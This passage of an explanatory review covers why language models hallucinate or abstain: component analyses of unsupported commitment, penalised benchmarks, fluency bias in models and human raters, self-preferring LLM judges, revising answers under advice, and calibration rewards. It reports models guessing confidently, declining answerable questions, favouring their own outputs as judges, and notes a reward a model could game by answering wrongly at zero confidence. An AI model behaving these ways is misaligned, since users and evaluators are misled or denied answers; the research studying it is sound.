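Here $z$ is a logit, the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability. The margin is the highest logit among tokens that don't begin an abstention minus the highest among tokens that do, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient". When it is positive, the most probable first token is one that begins an answer. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the most probable first token of an answer was about 26 times ($e^{3.25}$) as probable as that of an abstention. The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

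The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin in favour of answering, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this unsupported commitment. They attribute it to a failure of control, in which the models carry a signal that a question is unanswerable but do not act on it.

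To find out why, they split the margin into contributions from the model's components. A language model processes text in layers, and the attention heads and feed-forward blocks in each layer all add something to a running total. The margin is therefore a sum:

$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$ and $\kappa$ covers a few fixed terms.

The team gave every component a setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) and adjusted the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with pressure to raise every setting and once with pressure to lower every setting. Most settings followed the pressure. Components whose settings stayed high despite downward pressure promote commitment, and those whose settings stayed low despite upward pressure promote abstention. Together, these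 two groups made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components.

The commitment components tend to come earlier than the abstention components. Counting from the first layer, they outnumber the abstention components by more than two to one until about two thirds of the way through the model, and the numbers are nearly equal by the end. Even when a model correctly abstained, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through, then swung sharply towards abstention. When a model wrongly answered, the total kept moving towards answering until about 90% of the way through, and the late correction was too weak to reverse it.

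When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention components by up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even when that output was multiplied by 1,000, the models still gave many unsupported answers. By contrast, multiplying the commitment components' output by 10 eliminated nearly all unnecessary abstentions.

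Removing the commitment components turned abstentions into answers far more often than it turned answers into abstentions (31.7% against 3.4%). The opposite would be expected if these components simply promoted answering early on and later ones suppressed it. The selection method may explain the result, because it picks components by how differently they respond to answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they make an answer more likely overall. The commitment components seem to carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, which a model needs to determine when to abstain.

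### What the added policy improves

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide from these components' contributions whether the model should answer. Averaged over the ten models and three sets of questions, the share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. An equally small network that used randomly chosen components from elsewhere in the model reached only 69.4%, so the selected components hold useful information. The strongest rival method, which uses the model's activity more broadly, reached 79.2%. Nguyen and colleagues' network also raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not been trained on.

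Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The starting figures imply that half the test questions were unanswerable. If so, the overall accuracy implies that the models still answered about 24.5% of the unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. The network therefore improves decisions about when to answer, but it only modestly reduces the hallucinations that the study set out to explain.

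### Missing knowledge or an unused signal?

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to missing knowledge and bad incentives, while Nguyen and colleagues describe a model that has the relevant signal and fails to act on it. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different knowledge. A model can lack a fact and still detect that it lacks it. In the birthday example, the model has no information that distinguishes the right date from the other 364, but an unfamiliar name or an even spread of probability over dates could indicate that any answer would be a guess. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' internal activity carries information about their uncertainty.

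The incentive account could also explain why the signal has too little effect. Training that never rewards abstention does not teach a model to change its answer in response to signs of uncertainty. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model with and without a penalty for wrong answers, then compare their abstention components. If grading is responsible, the penalty should strengthen these components or activate them earlier.

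The unnecessary abstentions are harder to explain by incentives. A model that had learned only that guessing is rewarded would rarely decline a question it could answer, but these models declined almost a third of such questions. Developers also train assistants to admit ignorance and avoid false claims, which may have taught the models to abstain without teaching them exactly when. A model that distinguishes poorly between questions it can and can't answer would guess when it should abstain and abstain when it should answer, and Nguyen and colleagues found both errors.

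The two papers are hard to compare directly because they deal with different kinds of questions. Someone's birthday has an answer even if the model doesn't know it. Unsupported commitment concerns only questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and Nguyen and colleagues make no claims about wrong answers to answerable questions. Unanswerable questions may also contain a clue that they can't be answered, such as a reference to a distant future event, which a question about an obscure birthday lacks.

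Terven and colleagues' experiment does concern facts that the model may not know, and its results agree with those for the added policy. In both studies, a trained component that decides when to answer did better than the answering model's own preference or confidence. This suggests that some of the information needed for abstaining is available but poorly used. On NQ-Open, though, the selector did worse than abstaining on every question would have, so what it learned from one set of questions did not transfer well to another.

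### How often leading models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right:

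$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate ranges from zero, for a model that declines every question it can't answer, to 100%, for a model that guesses wrongly on all of them.

In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 because it answered more questions correctly, even though its hallucination rate was 88%.

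Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. Since it doesn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57%. The leading model now lacks the answer much less often, but when it does, it still guesses more than half the time.

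Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, and although the questions have changed since then, that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A low rate does not require much knowledge, however. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, 8%, and a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from September 2026.

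A penalty of 1 can also hide a change in how much a model guesses. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the earlier version. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, and the last column applies the penalty of 3 that goes with a threshold of 0.75:

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 |
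|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43.4 | −4.2 |

Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 points more right answers than the older model and 1.8 points more wrong ones. It is better on accuracy alone, but the two are level with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and the older model is ahead with a penalty of 3. At that higher penalty, both would score less than a model that always abstains. This last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the question did not state the higher penalty, and either model might have abstained more if it had.

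The same applies to the current leaders. A hypothetical model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would give wrong answers to only 1.6% of all the questions. Its net score would be 58, well behind Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would score 55, and Fable 5.2 would drop to about 43.

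## Mistaking fluent or familiar text for true text

When a model guesses instead of abstaining, its training favours probable text. Probable text is often true, so it is easy to mistake probability for truth. The term "fluency bias" can cover four separate claims about this mistake. Models may write probable text when the right answer is improbable. Models that grade answers may give higher scores to text they assign high probability. The wording of a chain of thought may change a model's confidence. Finally, people may trust fluent text, and because developers train models on people's ratings, this trust may shape the models too.

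### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a geometric mean of 0.71, so its perplexity is 1.4. If the last token were part of a rare surname and had a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be 5.2, about the same as for a text in which every token is one of five equally likely options.

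The same text can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another. Perplexity also differs from psychological fluency, which is how easily a person can process a text.

### When the right answer is improbable

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with exact answers, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure for each task is the same for any words, so the probability of the answer should not affect accuracy. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. Its accuracy at reversing lists was 97% for probable results and 53% for improbable ones.

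In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4 wrote a fluent but wrong sentence because the task, rather than the answer, was rare. GPT-4 had to decode a sentence by shifting each letter back 12 places. The answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The right answer is an ordinary sentence, and GPT-4 decoded it correctly when the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common in Internet text.

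A model can also make errors because the correct answer is improbable text. GPT-4 had to swap each article in a meaningless string of words with the word before it, which should have produced another meaningless string. Instead, it changed "few" to "flew" and rearranged the words into something closer to English.

These experiments are good evidence that the text of the right answer affects accuracy, because the researchers chose the text and kept the task the same. Ciphers are especially useful for this because, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out, the answer can be any text. Researchers can therefore vary the answer's probability separately from how common the cipher is and how many steps it takes. Still, improbable strings are usually also ungrammatical and meaningless, and any of these properties could make them harder for a model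 to write.

The effect shrank in early reasoning models but did not disappear. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It handled rare tasks much better than earlier models did. For instance, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But when a sorting task was made harder by starting every word with the same letter, o1-preview did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order.

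Premature commitment poorly explains o1-preview's results on improbable answers, because the model used more tokens on them and still got more of them wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may instead drift towards probable text as it writes its reasoning, or that it may consider several chains of thought and favour the one with the most plausible answer. They propose letting the model run code, since a program shifts letters the same way whatever they spell. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because o1-preview dates from 2024.

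Familiar problems can also mislead reasoning models. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to the conditions of elementary problems. Scores often fell by more than 60%, even for the best models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, and long reasoning did not seem to help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which asks how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies. In this version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and gave the usual growing sequence.

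As in the car-wash question, a familiar association overrides a requirement. However, a changed puzzle is both less familiar and more of a trick than the original. Researchers could find out how much familiarity matters by making equally subtle changes to puzzles the models have never seen.

### How far probability is a guide to truth

A preference for probable text would do little harm if probable answers were usually right. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether they are, using small open models on six sets of questions and tasks.

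Across different questions, a model's high-probability answers were often more accurate than its low-probability ones, most clearly in mathematics. This link tended to be stronger on tests where the model was more accurate. For base models, it was often reversed on a test of following instructions.

The link largely disappeared among repeated answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to each question and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong ones. On five of the six tests, the correlations centred on zero, so the more probable answer was equally likely to be better or worse. Mathematics was again the exception. Giving probable answers more weight in a vote among the samples was often less accurate than a simple majority vote.

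Probability can therefore help identify the questions a model is likely to get right, but it is a poor way to choose between two answers to the same question. This also limits the defence of human fluency bias that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, because a cue can be valid across many statements and still be useless for choosing between two rival ones. Zenn and Geiping mostly tested models with thinking mode off and replies of at most 3,072 tokens, so the result may not hold for long chains of thought.

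### Judges that prefer probable text

Developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges favour answers with low perplexity. They used multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, paired the right answer to each question with a wrong one, and told the judges to ignore the language. Most judges favoured English answers, whether right or wrong.

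English answers usually have a lower perplexity, which could explain this preference. To test this, the team measured the judge's perplexity over only the words that distinguished the two answers. GPT-4.1 first rewrote the answers in the judge's style, since an answer can have a high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently.

Judges tended to prefer the answer with the lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, leaned more towards an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English. Adding language to the statistical model improved its predictions most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

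This evidence is correlational. A judge that has learned the right answer will usually assign it a higher probability, so part of the correlation may reflect knowledge rather than bias. But the rewriting may have left some irrelevant differences in perplexity, which would make the link look weaker than it is. A better test would reword an answer to change its perplexity but not its meaning.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

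Judges may also prefer their own answers because they assign them high probability, an explanation Zhou and colleagues cite from a study by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri. But a judge that rates its own answers highly could be right about them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model.

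*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount, so replacing a judge with a closely related model would not help much either.

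These results don't establish whether familiarity is the cause, and two more direct tests give it limited support. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares only answers that a judge found highly predictable (low perplexity). If perplexity explained self-preference, the bias ratio in this group should be 1, meaning no bias. The ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions, so something other than perplexity must have affected the programming judgments, while the health result is close to what the familiarity explanation predicts. On programming tasks, the bias was stronger when the judge recognised the answer as its own.

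*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind judging after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness. Scores did change when the work was labeled as the judge's own or as another model's. The judges rated selections they had made rather than prose they had written. This removed the stylistic cues that might make a model's own text feel familiar, so the result is weak evidence against a preference for familiar wording.

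*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a judge model's self-preference against reference judgments of quality, and identifies answer style and the judge's post-training data as two factors that can reduce it.

### Phrases that move a model's confidence

The words in a model's own chain of thought could also make it more or less confident. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in the reasoning of seven open models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They made the model answer after each chain of thought and took the probability of the chosen option as its confidence. They used regression to find phrases of one to five words that predicted high or low confidence.

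The results do not match how humans express doubt. In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "perhaps" was associated with lower confidence, but "option perhaps answer" was associated with higher confidence. "I am unsure" was not among the main phrases. Some phrases probably reflect the type of question rather than the model's wording. "Km upstream" and "Pythagorean theorem" both predicted low confidence, perhaps because they come from mathematics problems that were hard for the model.

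To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told the models either to avoid or to use the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. If the phrases raise confidence, avoiding them should lower it and using them should raise it. The researchers report the expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy for each condition, which can be used to estimate mean confidence. Mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE if a model is overconfident in every confidence group. Otherwise, this sum is an upper limit.

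| | ECE: plain | Avoid | Use | Estimated confidence: plain | Avoid | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 0.925 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
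| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.603 | 0.706 | 0.542 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.377 |

Telling the models to avoid the phrases lowered the ECE in six of the seven. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that using the phrases made the models more overconfident. But telling the models to use the phrases also lowered the ECE in five of them. The two opposite instructions appear to have moved confidence in the same direction in six of the seven models.

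Changes in accuracy explain some of these results. Qwen2.5 answered 27.4% of the questions correctly with the plain prompt and 50.1% when it avoided the phrases, so its calibration improved even though its confidence seems to have risen. Phi-4 mini's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 24.5% when it used the phrases, which suggests the instruction disrupted its reasoning. The main prompts also seem to have mentioned overconfidence, which could change a model's confidence regardless of which phrases it used.

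The team also tried lowering the probability of the phrases while the model wrote, which requires no instruction. This reduced ECE in several models and generally preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases completely did not reliably help, and it sharply reduced accuracy in some models. The milder penalty is better evidence that the phrases matter and a more promising remedy.

Kim and Kang's experiment, which changed only the text before the answers, remains the clearest evidence that wording can change token probability. Neither study tests the illusory truth effect, however. Ozaki and colleagues linked repeated fragments such as "option option" to confidence, but such fragments are signs of a model stuck in a loop rather than claims it has seen before. A closer counterpart to the human experiments would show a model a false statement either once or several times, then compare its ratings of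 how true the statement is.

### People and fluent text

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were fluent inventions of the same length and tone, including one about silk production under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one summary without a label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with a display of how many claims had been verified.

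| | Fabricated | True | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

People did not reliably tell true summaries from fabricated ones when the summaries had no label. One participant described judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". But every summary was fluent, so the experiment cannot show that fluency caused people's trust. Testing that would require clumsily written versions of the same fabrications. The topics were also unevenly distributed. For instance, the fabricated summary with the display of verified claims was always about matcha tea.

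The display worked so well partly because the researchers made sure it was always right. When they tested an automatic version on 200 model answers, its score separated hallucinations from other answers with an AUC of 0.535, barely better than chance. Popular misconceptions can appear well supported online. Checking whether the model contradicted itself across five samples did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.601.

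More direct evidence shows that how a model words its certainty affects whether people rely on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants hard geography questions with the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied less on hedged replies than on emphatic ones. Earlier work had found that they rely even more on plain statements, which is how models usually answer.

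Such trust is often misplaced. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty, and Llama 3.1 8B in 49%. Hedging could therefore reduce overreliance, but its effect varies between languages. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, while the participants gave hedges less weight in Japanese, so the extra hedging did not make them safer.

A friendly manner can also increase trust in wrong answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if it was wrong. Tools for checking its claims made them more sceptical. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne are less optimistic about such tools in *The Decision to Verify* (2026). They found that a warm tone made people agree more with incorrect answers, and that some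 participants never checked anything although fact-checking tools were available, so tools that people have to open themselves may not reach the users who need them most.

### From people's ratings to models' habits

People's preferences can affect models through post-training, where developers often reward replies that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for a reply $y$ as its true quality plus a bonus for its probability under the model before this training, $\pi_0$:

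$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Training usually also includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best policy under these conditions is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their original probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With an exponent of 4, the probabilities become 87%, 11% and 2%. Even a small bias can have this effect if the penalty is weak, because the exponent depends on the ratio of the bias to the penalty.

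The paper's evidence for the bias comes from existing ratings of replies. Among replies that raters considered equally correct, those to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. This is a correlation, and the more probable replies could also be clearer or better organised, which would be good reasons to prefer them.

The same sharpening could contribute to confident errors. Zenn and Geiping tested methods that raise the probabilities of whole answers to a power, and found that the resulting text was more probable but not reliably more accurate. Sharpening could also help explain why the assistants in Huang and colleagues' study repeatedly gave the same false name with high probability. However, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can also concentrate a model's probability on a few replies, so the repeated names do not show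 that raters' preferences are responsible.

The paper's remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes instead of one. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a single popular joke, but a typical reply to a request for five has to contain several. In creative writing, this prompt made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did.

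The method is designed to produce varied answers, not true ones. A model that answered a question about someone's birthday with five different dates at 20% each would at least show that it was guessing, but only if those probabilities reflected its real uncertainty.

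## How well models judge and revise their own answers

A model that can tell when it is guessing could keep its firm answers and reconsider the shaky ones.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how well models revise their answers after receiving advice. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers then showed it advice from another language model, which agreed, disagreed or had its choice blanked out. They also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The first model could then change its answer. The researchers left its first answer visible in half the runs and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The adviser did not exist, so they could pair any advice with any question. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in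 all 36 combinations of advice, stated accuracy and answer visibility.

Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember the answer they just gave. A language model has access only to the text in its context, so deleting its answer from that text removes it completely. The researchers measured the model's confidence using the token probabilities of the two options, rescaled to improve calibration.

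| Advice | First answer | Model changed its answer | Confidence in first answer, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
| None | Shown | 0% | +0.21 |
| Agrees | Hidden | almost 0% | +0.05 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85% | −0.30 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39% | +0.09 |

(The 12% follows from the published averages.) The ideal in the last column comes from Bayes' rule. If the model has confidence $c$ in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, its confidence should become

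$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model should lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

In the second row of the table, the model saw its own answer but received no new information. Seeing the answer made it overconfident by 0.21, and it never changed that answer. Psychologists call this tendency in people choice-supportive bias.

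The fifth row shows the opposite fault. When the model could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, while supporting advice raised it only 1.1 times as much. The researchers also worked out how sure the model had to be before it resisted opposing advice more than half the time:

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence needed to resist, ideal | Confidence needed to resist, Gemma 3 12B |
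|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On two-option questions, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, yet the model usually followed it unless the model was at least 77% confident in its own answer. Even when its first answer was visible, the model gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight. Its tendency to keep a visible first answer largely offset this error, so the last row of the first table looks almost reasonable.

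### Why a model sticks to its own answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the model's tendency to keep its own answer when that answer is displayed. One was that the model simply copies whatever answer it sees. They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own, so it was not just copying. Another was that the model gives more weight to text in the conversation than to facts learned in training. But the bias was about as strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, where the model did not need facts from training.

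In the last experiment, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. An ideal reasoner would do the reverse, because another model's answer is new evidence and one's own earlier answer is not. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself.

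The researchers suggest that models yield too much because training on people's ratings can teach them to defer to users. They did not test this explanation. Simple deference would also make a model give too much weight to advice that agrees with its answer, but Gemma hardly did this.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, although the o1-preview test used only 150 questions per condition. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. All of these models are old, and the experiment used short answers without discussion, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current model behaves in a long conversation.

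Kumaran and colleagues found no confirmation bias in the latitude experiment, because the model gave opposing evidence more weight than supporting evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) used a different task, in which models reason from general rules and then receive evidence that weakens the conclusion. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly labelled the new evidence as weakening the conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode showed almost no bias. The two studies may differ because the contrary evidence in the latitude experiment was another model's verdict, whereas models in *DERELAB* had to work out for themselves what the evidence implied.

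*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models also tended to change their answers after researchers withdrew some of the supporting information, even when the answers were still justified. Telling models to change their minds more readily is therefore a risky remedy for confident errors, because it could also make them abandon correct answers.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

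A confidence score that researchers calculate from token probabilities may not affect the model's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects models' decisions to abstain.

In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and its confidence was recorded. It got 63.7% right. It was then given the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a false warning that some might have no correct answer. This time, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty, question wording or the availability of relevant sources did. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

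Abstaining reduced wrong answers from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but it also reduced right answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. The remaining wrong answers include the confident errors that matter most here, because a model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain would still give a wrong answer it is sure of.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, the team steered Gemma 3 27B. They collected 25 correct answers where the model had strongly preferred its best option to abstaining and 25 where it had only weakly preferred it, then steered along the average difference in the model's activity between the two groups. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

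A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the four answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks because the model picks its most probable option, so moving probability away from abstention is almost the same as making the model abstain less. The researchers also built the steering direction from the gap between answering and abstaining. Although the experiment shows that this internal signal controls abstention, the signal may represent a readiness to answer as much as a judgment that the answer is right.

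The confidence signal was also a poor predictor of whether answers were correct. When the steering changed from low to high confidence, the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that about half of the additional answers were correct. The team found no sign that the model's decision to abstain used any information about the answer's correctness other than its confidence.

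In a further experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than $T$ per cent sure, and varied $T$. The model followed the instruction, but very cautiously. Its behaviour fits a rule in which a model with confidence $C$ is equally likely to answer or abstain at

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would answer at any threshold below 80%. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find a prompt that worked well. Both results complicate Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a confidence threshold in test questions, since a model may not apply the threshold as written.

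The team also asked each model, in a separate step, to rate its confidence in words. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for the token probabilities. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each seems to reflect part of a richer internal signal.

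*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that many models have some information about what they would answer before they write it. Researchers asked models to give a different answer from their earlier one without showing them the earlier answer. Many models changed their answers more often than after a neutral prompt, and most of these models usually moved to what had been their second choice.

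### Rewarding honest confidence

If a model acts on its confidence, making that confidence more accurate should improve its decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not help, because it gives the same reward for a right answer whether the model is sure or guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state its confidence $q$ after each answer and made the reward depend partly on $q$.

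They used the Brier score, which weather forecasters have relied on since 1950. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is $(q-a)^2$, and lower is better. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The expected reward depends on the confidence the model reports:

| Reported confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
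|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

For 60%, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. Reporting 100% earns slightly more when the answer is right but loses much more when it is wrong, so honesty pays better on average. The same holds for any chance $p$ of being right, because the expected reward simplifies to

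$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only if the model reports $q = p$. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score alone would not encourage right answers, because a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, report 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. With the combined reward, this strategy scores 0, which is less than an honest attempt scores on average if it has any chance of being right. Not every scoring rule prevents the strategy. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.07 on average, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

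Progressive confidence shaping rewards how confidence develops during reasoning, whereas this reward depends only on the final statement. It directly penalises a confident error, which earns −1, while a wrong answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. Developers also do not have to choose a threshold for abstaining, because users can decide how much confidence they need.

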